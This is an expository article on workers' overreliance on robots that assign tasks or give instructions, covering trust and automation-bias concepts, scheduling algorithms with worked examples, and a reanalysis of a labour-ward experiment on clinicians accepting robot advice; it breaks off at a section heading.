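# Overreliance on robots that assign tasks or give instructions to people at work

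## What it means to rely too much on a robot that gives instructions

An instructing robot assigns tasks to people, recommends assignments, gives orders or guides people from place to place. Overreliance on such a robot means following it when the person's own judgement, or another available source, would have done better. Human–robot interaction, the field that studies this problem, took many of its concepts from earlier studies of autopilots and automated factories. Those concepts need some adjustment when the machine gives the instructions and a person does the work.

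In a hypothetical pump workshop, a wheeled robot carries parts between benches and tells each worker which job to do next. One afternoon it sends a fitter to the press at bench 4 to seat a batch of bearings. The robot's schedule lists the press as working, but someone on the morning shift has left a handwritten note on it to warn that the gauge reads too high and bearings do not seat fully. The fitter should instead fit the bearings by hand at bench 2, though that would take longer. The robot has already moved on to the next worker, and nearly all its assignments that week were good. If the fitter uses the press, nobody will notice a problem until a pump fails.

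### Trust, reliance and compliance

It is easy to see whether the fitter goes to bench 4, but harder to tell why she goes. Much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish what people do from their reasons for doing it.

The usual definition of trust comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot's output determine what one does. Lee and See connect the two through a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on the intention if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to engage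 it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine.

Compliance is broader than reliance, because it means doing what the robot says for any reason, including politeness or fear of a penalty. If the fitter believes the note but runs the press anyway because her supervisor reviews every refusal, she complies without trusting the robot. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Salem and colleagues observed something close to this. A robot that behaved erratically made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they carried out its requests just as willingly. The fitter can also trust the robot without complying,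 for example if she thinks it is excellent but stays where she is because a foreman has told her to finish the pump she is working on.

A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor measure of overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make the same point about language models in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They describe overreliance as a behaviour that is not linearly related to trust, since people also rely on a system to save time, lighten their workload or avoid risk. Training the fitter to be more sceptical would therefore help if she overestimates the robot, but not if she already doubts it and fears the supervisor.

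### Misuse, disuse and overtrust

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the standard terms for two opposite errors, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms commonly cause it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. For disuse they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Running the faulty press would be misuse. If the fitter then ignored the robot for the rest of the month, including on days when its assignments were better than her own guesses, that would be disuse, and it would also harm the workshop.

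The terms "use", "misuse" and "disuse" come from work on operators who can switch a machine on or off, and Parasuraman and Riley define "use" as doing so voluntarily. A worker who takes instructions from a robot seldom has that choice. Someone else bought the robot and decided what it may assign, and the worker decides whether to follow each instruction. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse" of automation, in which designers automate functions, and managers introduce them, without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. When a worker follows a bad assignment, part of the cause may therefore be a decision about how to install the robot.

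How much a worker should rely on a robot depends on how good the robot is at the particular task. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a machine's capabilities. For a robot that gives instructions, it is more useful to compare its reliability with how much the person relies on it, because an observer can measure both. Lee and See also define resolution as how precisely trust follows changes in capability. If a robot gets much worse and the worker's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the robot or particular times. The pump robot may be very good at tracking which workers are free and bad at tracking the condition of the machines. A fitter whose trust has high specificity would rely on it to know who is free but check what it reports about the machines. She would also be more careful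 when its data are likely to be stale, such as just after a change of shift.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Aroyo and colleagues use a definition from Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, in which a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate how likely the robot is to make a mistake, how serious the consequences would be, or both. A fitter who knows exactly how often the robot errs can therefore still overtrust it, if she thinks a badly seated bearing would mean ten minutes of rework when it would actually burst a pump at a customer's plant.

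Overreliance is related to complacency and automation bias. Complacency is a drop in vigilance towards a system that still needs watching. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system when other information contradicts it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide it into a weak and a strong form. The bias is weak if the fitter starts the press without glancing at the note, because she did not consult contrary evidence that was readily accessible. It is strong if she reads the note but starts the press anyway because she assumes the robot must have later information. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as close to complacency and plausibly negligent, while in the strong form the operator hands her judgement over to the machine. The two forms need different remedies, since a more conspicuous note would help only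 if the fitter had not read it.

People can also rely too much on a robot when it gives no prompt. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came. For example, a fitter used to the robot's warnings about faulty machines may take the absence of a warning as proof that the press is sound.

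There is only weak evidence that people who generally trust machines are more likely to miss their failures. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but that this needs more study.

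### Four roles on a ten-level scale

FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. A robot that gives instructions takes over a supervisor's function. It can do so to different degrees, and this section distinguishes four roles.

A robot that recommends an assignment leaves the choice to the worker or a manager. A robot that assigns tasks gives each job to a particular person, and other people's jobs then depend on that assignment, so a refusal affects them too. A robot that commands tells someone to do a particular thing now. A robot that guides leads a person somewhere, as one did in a well-known experiment with a simulated fire evacuation, and the person keeps deciding along the way whether to follow.

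The common measure of such differences is a scale of ten levels of automation. It originated in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The table paraphrases the levels in the form now in general use and shows approximately where the four roles fall on the scale.

| Level | What the machine does | Role of an instructing robot |
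|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Recommending |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Recommending |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommending; guiding, at each turn |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Assigning, with approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Assigning, with a right to object |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Assigning without a right to object; commanding |
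| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | None for the instruction itself |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | None for the instruction itself |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | None |

No instruction falls at the top of the scale, because the person who must carry it out has to receive it. But a robot may announce every assignment and disclose its reasons only on request, or never, which puts the assignment at level 7 and the reasons at level 8 or above.

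The scale fits instructing robots imperfectly, because Sheridan and Verplank had in mind machines that act for themselves. Later critics objected that a single scale hides too much, and split automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. This division suits the pump workshop well, where a robot that orders the fitter to run the press makes almost all of the choice but leaves the execution to her. Because she still does the work, she could stop the error at every level if she has the time, knowledge and freedom to do so. Whether she feels entitled to refuse depends partly on legitimacy, meaning whether she accepts the robot's power over her as proper.

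People also seem to defer more to specific advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action rather than just supporting the person's analysis. That would make a robot at level 4 riskier in this respect than one at level 2. The finding concerns automated decision aids in general, so applying it to a robot on a shop floor is an inference.

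### When following the robot stops paying

Suppose that each assignment is a choice between two jobs, one of which is right, and that the fitter picks the right one 75% of the time on her own. The robot is right 90% of the time, so if she always follows it, she does 15 percentage points better than she would alone, and her reliance is justified. Then a sensor fault or a new product line reduces the robot's accuracy to 60%. If she still always follows it, she does 15 points worse than she would alone. She is now relying on the robot too much, although her behaviour hasn't changed.

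Following the robot helps or hurts only when it and the fitter disagree. If their errors are independent, the robot with 90% accuracy is right and she is wrong in 22.5 cases out of 100 (0.90 × 0.25), and the reverse holds in 7.5 (0.10 × 0.75). The robot is therefore right in three out of four disagreements. At 60% accuracy, the figures are 15 and 30, so the robot is right in only one disagreement out of three. A worker may have correctly learned that the robot is usually right when they disagree, but this is no longer true after its accuracy drops.

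The comparison changes if some errors waste more time than others. Suppose each of the fitter's wrong choices wastes one minute on average and each of the robot's wastes ten. Over 100 jobs, she wastes 25 minutes if she chooses for herself and 100 if she follows the 90% robot. Someone who looks only at the percentages will follow the robot and waste 75 more minutes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misuse and disuse as poor choices between an automated and a manual way of doing a task. Its list of causes includes misjudging what each way is worth and failing to recognise that both are available. A robot that gives instructions makes it easy to miss that there is a choice, because an assignment that names only the press at bench 4 doesn't remind the fitter that bench 2 exists.

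### Why one followed error proves little

Definitions differ on how to count a single mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers commonly define overreliance as adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or delegating to the system when one should not. Under the first half of that definition, the fitter overrelies every time she follows a bad assignment. If she follows the 90% robot, this happens ten times in every 100 jobs, but if she knows nothing more about the individual jobs, her only alternative is to trust herself and make 25 errors. It is more sensible to judge her reliance on the robot across many instructions, against the best alternative open to her, and to keep the term "false acceptance" for accepting a single bad instruction.

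A worker doesn't have to stop following a robot the first time she sees it fail. Suppose she gets 75 jobs in 100 right on her own, the robot normally gets 90 right, and she starts out thinking there is a 1 in 20 chance that its accuracy has fallen to 60%. A wrong assignment is four times as likely if the robot has degraded, so one error raises that chance to about 17%, and she can still expect about 85 right jobs in 100 by following it. After a second error in a row, the chance is about 46% and she can expect about 76 right jobs, hardly better than on her own. After a third, the chance is about 77% and she can expect only about 67, so she should rely on herself. A different starting estimate would change when she should switch, but some persistence after a failure is compatible with good calibration.

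People also make the same mistakes without a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, but 75% of the pilots followed it. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine. The difference between the groups is evidence of automation bias, but a single pilot's error is not, because that pilot might have made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

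All these averages describe a fitter who knows nothing special about the job before her. The note on the press gives her a specific reason to think this assignment is wrong, however good the robot's record. Jovchevski and colleagues count an act as automation bias only if contrary evidence of this kind was available, and they exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. So if the note had fallen behind the press, or if the robot's pace had left her no time to read it, the bearings would be just as loose, but her error would not count as automation bias.

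## How a robot decides who does what, and how its mistakes stay hidden

Before the robot gives the fitter at bench 4 a job, its software works out which worker does which task (task allocation) and then the order of the tasks (sequencing). The resulting plan covers the whole workshop, but she sees only one line of it. To judge whether that line is a mistake, she would often need to know the rest of the plan and the data behind it.

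### Two workers and two tasks

Take two workers, A and B, and two tasks. A needs 4 minutes for task 1 and 6 for task 2, while B needs 5 and 9. The software represents each possible pairing with a binary variable, which can only be 0 or 1. If x(A,1) = 1, A does task 1, and if x(A,1) = 0, she doesn't. The software then looks for the values that make the objective, here the total working time, as small as possible:

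4·x(A,1) + 6·x(A,2) + 5·x(B,1) + 9·x(B,2)

Constraints limit the choice. Here each task must go to exactly one worker and each worker must take exactly one task, which leaves two plans. If A does task 1 and B does task 2, the work takes 4 + 9 = 13 minutes. If they swap, it takes 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. The swap is better even though A is faster than B at both tasks, because she saves 3 minutes on task 2 but only 1 on task 1.

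Suppose the robot's record lists 10 minutes for A on task 2, perhaps because someone timed her in her first week. The 11-minute plan then appears to take 15 minutes, so the robot picks the 13-minute plan. A has the task she does fastest and sees nothing wrong. B has a task he is slow at, but he is slower than A at both, so he has little reason to complain. The work also takes as long as the robot forecast, so nobody sees a delay that would prompt them to check the data. If A and B work side by side and only the finishing time matters, the same wrong record makes the robot pick a plan that finishes after 9 minutes over one that would finish after 6.

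A smaller error would have done no harm, because the robot keeps the better plan as long as it estimates that A needs less than 8 minutes for task 2. Above 8 minutes, the robot changes the plan and the error tends to last, because A no longer does task 2 and no new timing replaces the old one. If the record had listed 3 minutes instead, the robot would have given A task 2, and A would have taken twice as long as forecast, which would have exposed the mistake. A robot that updates its estimates only from finished jobs will therefore tend to correct its optimistic errors about a worker and keep its pessimistic ones.

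A could find the fault if she saw the figure of 10 minutes next to her name, but without it she would have no particular reason to look. She also can't fix the plan alone, because if she moves to task 2, she and B will both be doing it and nobody will be doing task 1.

### A labour ward as a scheduling problem

Real schedules also have to deal with shared rooms, deadlines and uncertainty. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, studied how nurses and doctors from a labour and delivery floor used a robot's advice. Their extended version of the study, *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (2018), sets out the scheduling problem in full. On the ward, the resource nurse has to solve this problem, deciding which nurse looks after which patient and which room each patient occupies.

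| Part of the model | On the ward | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The care of one patient, in several stages of labour | The stages follow one another in order |
| Worker | A nurse | Her patients may not need more effort than she has to give |
| Resource | A room, such as a labour room or operating room | A room holds one patient at a time |
| Time limits | A shortest and longest duration for each stage, and deadlines | Start and finish times must respect them |
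| Binary variables | Whether a certain nurse, or a certain room, serves a certain stage in a certain time slot; whether the ward commits to the task at all | Each stage of a task that the ward commits to needs a nurse and a room |
| Objective | A quantity for the schedule to minimise | None |

The constraint on effort limits how much work the software can assign to a nurse at once. For example, if a nurse has a capacity of 2 and an ordinary patient takes up 1, she can look after two such patients. A patient who is pushing takes up 2, so the nurse can't be assigned anyone else. The model treats the number of arriving patients and the length of each stage as random because neither is known in advance. The length of each stage depends on factors such as the type of patient and how far labour has progressed.

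Gombolay and colleagues model a stressful shift with 20 patients who each have three stages, 10 nurses, 20 rooms, and 12 hours divided into 72 ten-minute slots. This gives 10 × 20 × 3 × 72 = 43,200 binary variables for the nurses, 86,400 for the rooms and 20 for the commitments to patients. Together they allow 2^129,620 combinations, a number with about 39,000 digits. Gombolay and colleagues give a far larger worst-case figure, 2^74,649,600,000, because they multiply the three counts when adding them would be enough.

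Exact solvers usually use branch and bound, a search that avoids trying every combination by discarding whole groups of plans once it can show that none of them beats the best plan so far. But the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and a resource nurse can't wait while patients' conditions change.

The other obstacle is that nobody has written down the objective, and a faster computer would not change that. Gombolay and colleagues note that experts are good at listing the factors they consider in a decision but much worse at describing how they weigh them. A resource nurse may be able to say that she looks at the type of patient and how busy each nurse is, but she probably can't say how many minutes of delay would justify giving a nurse a second patient.

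### Learning from the nurses' choices

Gombolay and colleagues therefore had a program imitate the nurses' decisions. Seven resource nurses used a simulator for a total of two and a half hours. Their sessions covered 60 hours of simulated ward time and produced just over 3,000 decisions. For each decision, the program compared the assignment the nurse made with each one she could have made instead.

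Suppose a new patient arrives when nurse P has no patients, Q has one and R has two, and the resource nurse chooses P. The program subtracts the features of each rejected option from those of the chosen one. For the number of current patients, this gives 0 − 1 = −1 and 0 − 2 = −2, which the program labels 1, for "better". It also subtracts the other way round, which gives +1 and +2, and labels these 0. One choice among three options therefore yields four training examples. The real comparisons also include the type of patient, the type of bed and whether the bed is free.

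From these examples the program builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the differences. Given any two possible assignments q and r, the tree outputs f(q,r) = 1 if q should come before r and 0 otherwise. When the ward needs a new decision, the program compares every option with every other one and adds up the wins:

score(q) = sum of f(q,r) over all other options r

It recommends the option with the highest score. In the example, P beats both Q and R, Q beats only R, and R beats neither, so the new patient goes to P. This takes far less computation than searching through complete schedules and needs no explicit objective.

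The program can only learn from the features in its data. If the resource nurse chose P because P speaks the patient's language, and the data don't include languages, the tree will link the choice to P's light workload instead. Next time, it may recommend a nurse who has a light workload but doesn't speak the patient's language.

Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, tested the same method on other scheduling problems. With artificial data, it picked the correct next action up to 95% of the time after only 15 example schedules. It also coped with a demonstrator who chose wrongly up to 20% of the time. This suggests the method can handle occasional slips, but it probably wouldn't correct a bad habit that all the experts share, because the program would learn the habit as if it were good practice. Nurses and physicians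 later accepted 90% of the program's good recommendations. However, experts may well approve of a program that copies their own errors, and Gombolay and colleagues caution that acceptance doesn't prove that advice is good.

The learned method alone doesn't guarantee the quality of its schedules, so Gombolay and colleagues also used it to supply a first schedule for a branch-and-bound search. In a missile-defence problem, the combination reached its solutions up to 9.5 times faster than an optimisation approach. But such a search needs a written objective, which the labour ward doesn't have.

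### Where the mistakes get in

In the two-worker example, stale data sent the fitter to the faulty press. Perception can also introduce errors. On the labour ward, staff copy each patient's status onto a whiteboard by hand, and in a pilot there the robot read the board using computer vision. If a nurse forgets to update the board, or the software misreads a digit, the robot may produce a schedule that would be sensible for a different set of patients.

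Better data don't help if the model can't represent them. Suppose the workshop's software can list a press only as working or out of order. The press at bench 4 runs, but its gauge reads too high, so neither state is right. If the software also has no constraint linking a gauge's accuracy to the jobs that depend on it, even a fitter who reports the fault immediately can't describe it to the robot.

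The objective can be wrong even when all the data are right. A manager who wants to share work fairly might ask the software to make the heaviest workload as light as possible, or to make the lightest workload as heavy as possible. These objectives are easy to confuse, but they can lead to different plans. Suppose B now needs 7 minutes for task 1 and 5 for task 2, while A still needs 4 and 6. If A does task 1 and B does task 2, they work for 4 and 5 minutes. If they swap, they work for 6 and 7. Given the first objective, the software picks the quicker plan. Given the second, it picks the slower one, because the lightest workload in that plan is 6 minutes rather than 4, and each worker gets the task that he or she is worse at. *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) gives the first objective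 in its formal statement of a scheduling problem and the second in its description of the algorithm that solved it.

Whether a worker can notice a robot's mistake depends largely on whether the instruction can be carried out. If a robot recommends putting a new patient in an occupied room, anyone who looks into the room will see the problem. If it recommends assigning her to a nurse who already has patients, the advice is bad only if another nurse is free, and the nurse who receives the patient may not know whether one is. Gombolay and colleagues list both as examples of low-quality advice. Software that checks its plans against the constraints will remove impossible recommendations, which is worthwhile, but the remaining mistakes are the ones workers are least able to notice. After months without an absurd instruction, a worker may conclude that the plausible ones are sound too.

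### Giving the robot authority over the schedule

Letting people do some of the allocation themselves would at least require them to look at the whole plan. Gombolay and colleagues (2015) tested this with 24 participants. Each participant assembled a Lego model with a wheeled robot that could only fetch parts and an experimenter who played a human assistant. The team had to fetch, inspect and build eight kits of parts, completing each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. Only one team member could use each station at a time.

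Every participant worked under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In the manual condition, the participant allocated all the tasks. In the semi-autonomous condition, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot allocated the rest. In the autonomous condition, the robot allocated everything. In all three, the robot sequenced the tasks and told people when to start. Its algorithm, Tercio, picks an allocation, puts the tasks in order while checking at each step that the schedule still meets the time limits, and then moves on to the next-best allocation. In this experiment, it ran for 25 rounds and kept the best schedule.

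| Who allocated the tasks | Mean planning time (seconds) | Mean assembly time (seconds) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |
| The participant and the robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |

The robot's schedules were better, but most of its advantage came from planning faster. Of the 347 seconds between the top and bottom rows, planning accounts for 285 and assembly for 62. The planning gap might shrink with practice, since each participant allocated the whole team's work only once. When people had a say, they also made the mistake of giving themselves 11 or 12% more work than the robot gave them, perhaps because they underestimated how long their own tasks would take.

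Participants said they would be most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer partial control. One participant called planning for three team members "a headache", but another found it "soul-sucking" to take the thinking away from workers. Some wanted the robot to assign tasks but let people override it.

In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to write the schedules on paper, while Tercio produced them. Participants trusted and respected this human colleague more than others had trusted and respected the robot. But giving the robot a say in the allocation raised people's opinion of it more than giving the human a say raised their opinion of the human. This suggests that the robot seemed valuable partly because it could schedule.

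These results are good evidence that people may welcome a robot that schedules well, but much weaker evidence that they should leave the scheduling to it, because the experiment had nothing like A's out-of-date record. The experimenters timed each participant on every kit in a training round just before the trials, so the robot's data were about as current as possible. They gave participants everyone's expected times to use when allocating tasks. Someone who left all the allocation to the robot would have had no figures to check, unless they remembered them from an earlier trial. The participants were mostly students and young professionals, whose jobs the robot didn't threaten, and each spent only one 90-minute session with it.

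Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017), in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, examined a drawback that the earlier study hadn't measured, the loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's ability to perceive what is going on, understand it and predict what will happen next. The experiment used a similar Lego task and the same three ways of dividing authority, but each participant experienced only one of them. Participants had three minutes to study the finished schedule. About 200 seconds into the task, the experimenter stopped the work and asked what each team member had done, was doing and would do next, and who would take over the remaining tasks if the robot dropped out.

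The score counted mistakes, so zero was perfect. A participant who said the robot was fetching kit E when it was idle made one mistake. A participant who said the assistant was building kit D when he was building kit A made two, because the answer included a wrong task and left out the right one. Participants knew less about what their team was doing when the robot had more authority over the schedule. All of them had time to read the schedule, so a likely explanation is that people remember a plan better if they had to work it out.

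The experiment was small. The paper's three experiments had 17, 18 and 20 participants, so each of the three conditions here had at most about seven people. Still, the result points the same way as older research on automation. In a 1999 study by Endsley and Kaber, which the paper cites, higher levels of automation improved performance while the automation worked but left people performing much worse when it failed. Gombolay and colleagues warn that the loss of awareness could matter most where the robot is not very reliable, such as in new manufacturing applications.

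The paper's other experiments suggest that people are poor judges of a schedule they are working to. The robot drew up schedules that took about equally long but differed in how busy participants were and whether they got the tasks they preferred. Participants' impressions of the team's efficiency still differed between the schedules. They apparently judged the whole schedule partly by their own share of it, as A does when she gets her fastest task and assumes that all is well. Participants were also usually willing to give up their preferred tasks for the team. This helps teamwork, but it also means that a worker with an unsuitable job may assume that someone else benefits from it.

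### What language models would change

In the Lego experiments, Tercio sent each team member short text messages saying when to start or finish a subtask. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, could give the same instructions in conversation. It could also collect information for the scheduler or choose the assignments itself. The Lego experiments don't show how this would affect overreliance, which is a separate question from whether people like a good scheduler.

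The clearest benefit of a language model would be in collecting information. A fitter could tell the robot that the gauge on the press at bench 4 reads too high, and the model could turn her remark into a constraint that keeps bearings off that press. This would help with facts the designers didn't think to include, as long as the scheduler can accept new constraints. It would also add another step at which the robot could misinterpret what it is told. If the model records the press as out of order, the workshop loses a machine that could still do other jobs, and the schedule will look reasonable anyway.

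If the language model chooses the assignments directly, the robot loses an exact solver's guarantee that every plan satisfies the stated constraints. A separate program can check the plan and send it back if it breaks a constraint. That check would catch a plan that sends two people to the same station, but it would pass the 13-minute plan for A and B because that plan breaks no constraints.

Explanations need the most care. If A asks why she has task 1, a language model could answer that she is the fastest on the team at it. This is true, since she needs 4 minutes and B needs 5, and it would probably satisfy her, but the plan would still be wrong. It would be more useful to tell her that the robot expects her to need 10 minutes for task 2, because she knows she needs 6 and could spot the mistake.

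## Measuring overreliance, with a hospital experiment as the example

A worker who receives a plausible assignment often can't tell whether it is a mistake, and an observer usually can't either. Experimenters therefore deliberately give people a mixture of good and bad advice, record which is which, and count how often people accept each kind. Gombolay and colleagues did this on the labour ward, using the scheduling program that had learned from resource nurses. They concluded that clinicians depended on a robot about as appropriately as on a computer, and that the robot helped them when the quality of the advice changed. Their counts don't settle the first conclusion and give little support to the second.

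### Good and bad advice, accepted and refused

Advice is good or bad, and a person accepts or refuses it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Bad advice | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad recommendations that a person accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of good recommendations that she refuses. Suppose the pump robot gives the fitter 100 assignments, of which 10 are bad. She accepts 4 of the bad ones and refuses 9 of the 90 good ones. Her false acceptance rate is 40% and her false rejection rate is 10%. A manager who counted only her 13 total errors would not see that she accepted 4 of the 10 bad assignments.

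The names of these outcomes vary. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice, uses "detrimental adherence" for false acceptance and "detrimental override" for false rejection. Other papers use the terms "Type I error" and "Type II error", which are easy to mix up.

### The labour-ward experiment

Gombolay and colleagues recruited 17 physicians and nurses for the version of the experiment published in 2016 and 24 for the one published in 2018. Each participant played the resource nurse in a simulated ward that a hospital had developed for training. Participants watched an eight-minute video, then worked through four ten-minute sessions, each representing about four hours on the ward. An adviser occasionally interrupted to recommend a nurse or a room for a patient.

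In two sessions the adviser was a Nao, a small humanoid robot that stayed in one place and gestured as it spoke. In the other two the adviser was the computer alone. Both used the same synthetic male voice, and every recommendation also appeared as text on the screen, so the main difference was the robot's body. The participant clicked a button to accept or reject each recommendation, and the buttons worked only after the voice had finished.

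Each adviser gave good advice in one session and bad advice in the other, and nobody told the participants which was which. Good advice was the option that the program ranked highest. Bad advice was the option it ranked lowest, either among all the options or among only the feasible ones. Choosing from all the options usually produced something impossible, while choosing from the feasible ones might send a patient to triage just after an operation. The two sessions with bad advice came either both before or both after the two with good advice.

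The 2018 version gives these counts:

| Adviser | Good advice accepted | Good advice refused | Bad advice accepted | Bad advice refused | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 | 20 | 26 | 178 | 12.7% | 9.6% |
| Computer | 176 | 27 | 21 | 193 | 9.8% | 13.3% |

Clinicians accepted somewhat more of the robot's advice than the computer's, both good and bad, but neither difference is statistically significant. If the robot and the computer really had the same false acceptance rate, a gap at least this large would still occur about a third of the time (p = 0.34). For false rejection, it would occur about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24).

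The running text may give readers the opposite impression from the counts. In the 2018 version, Gombolay and colleagues define a Type I error as accepting low-quality advice, but the Type I rates they then report, 9.6% for the robot and 13.3% for the computer, are the false rejection rates. The text of the 2016 paper appears to swap the labels too. Later in the 2018 version, when they discuss changes in advice quality, they use "Type I" as they defined it.

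The direction of the result also changed between the two versions. In 2016, 17 clinicians accepted 16 of the robot's 146 bad recommendations (11.0%) and 19 of the computer's 145 (13.1%). In 2018, with 24 participants, the acceptance rate was higher for the robot. The description of an enlarged sample suggests that the 24 include the original 17. If so, the reversal came from the seven new participants, who accepted 10 of 58 bad recommendations from the robot and 2 of 69 from the computer.

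In the 2018 counts, the false acceptance rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with the robot than with the computer. If every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower to 9 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, but also with clinicians accepting bad advice almost twice as often from a robot. Gombolay and colleagues ran a test designed to show that two rates are practically equal, and it succeeded for the "Type I" rate but apparently not for the "Type II" rate. Because of the swapped labels, it is unclear which of these is false acceptance.

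Of the advice clinicians accepted, 87.9% was good when it came from the robot and 89.3% when it came from the computer. These percentages depend heavily on how often the adviser is wrong, and about half the recommendations in the experiment were bad. If the robot were wrong only 5% of the time and clinicians accepted good and bad advice at the same rates as they did in the experiment, 99.3% of the advice they accepted would be good, but they would be no better at catching a mistake. In practice they would probably get worse at it, because people who seldom get bad advice have less reason to look for it.

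### Discrimination and the tendency to accept

A nurse could reduce her false acceptance rate to zero by refusing all advice. Measuring whether she can tell good advice from bad therefore requires looking at how often she accepts each. Signal detection theory does this with two numbers: d′, which measures how well she tells them apart, and c, which measures how ready she is to accept advice regardless of its quality.

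The theory assumes that every recommendation gives the nurse an impression of how good it is. Good recommendations tend to make a better impression than bad ones, but the two groups overlap. She accepts a recommendation if her impression of it is above a certain cut-off. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide, and the nurse accepts bad recommendations as often as good ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this model for people who work with an automated aid.

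Let H be the share of good advice that she accepts and F the share of bad advice that she accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. For the robot in the 2018 version, H is 0.904 and F is 0.127, which gives d′ = 1.30 + 1.14 = 2.44. For the computer, d′ = 1.11 + 1.29 = 2.40. The 2016 counts also give a d′ of about 2.4 for both. Clinicians could therefore tell good advice from bad fairly well, and about equally well whether it came from the robot or the computer.

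A negative c means a person leans towards accepting. It is −0.08 for the robot and +0.09 for the computer, so clinicians may have been slightly more willing to say yes to the robot. But the gap of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance.

A tendency to accept advice, shown by a negative c, is not a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking in this way and finds that a negative c improves results when the adviser is more accurate than the person, but can harm them when the person is more accurate. A fitter whose c stays the same when the pump robot's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% is badly calibrated, but this can't be detected from c alone.

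When each person makes few decisions, d′ can be infinite. Someone who accepts all of 10 good recommendations and none of 10 bad ones has acceptance rates of 1 and 0, for which z is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The rates become 10.5/11 and 0.5/11, and d′ is about 3.4.

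The more serious limitation is that d′ lumps all bad advice together. The published counts from the labour ward don't separate impossible recommendations from plausible but unwise ones. Suppose half of the robot's 204 bad recommendations were impossible and clinicians refused every one of them. All 26 false acceptances would then come from the other 102, a rate of 25%, and d′ for the plausible mistakes would be about 2.0. The rate for plausible mistakes matters most to a hospital, because software can filter out the impossible ones. The counts also don't distinguish mistakes that waste ten minutes from those that endanger a patient.

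The program's top choice was counted as good, but it might also sometimes have been poor, and a nurse's refusal of it for a sound reason would still be counted as a false rejection. Gombolay and colleagues had obstetricians and other labour-ward professionals review what the program had learned, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't show whether any particular choice was good.

### Did the robot help when the advice changed?

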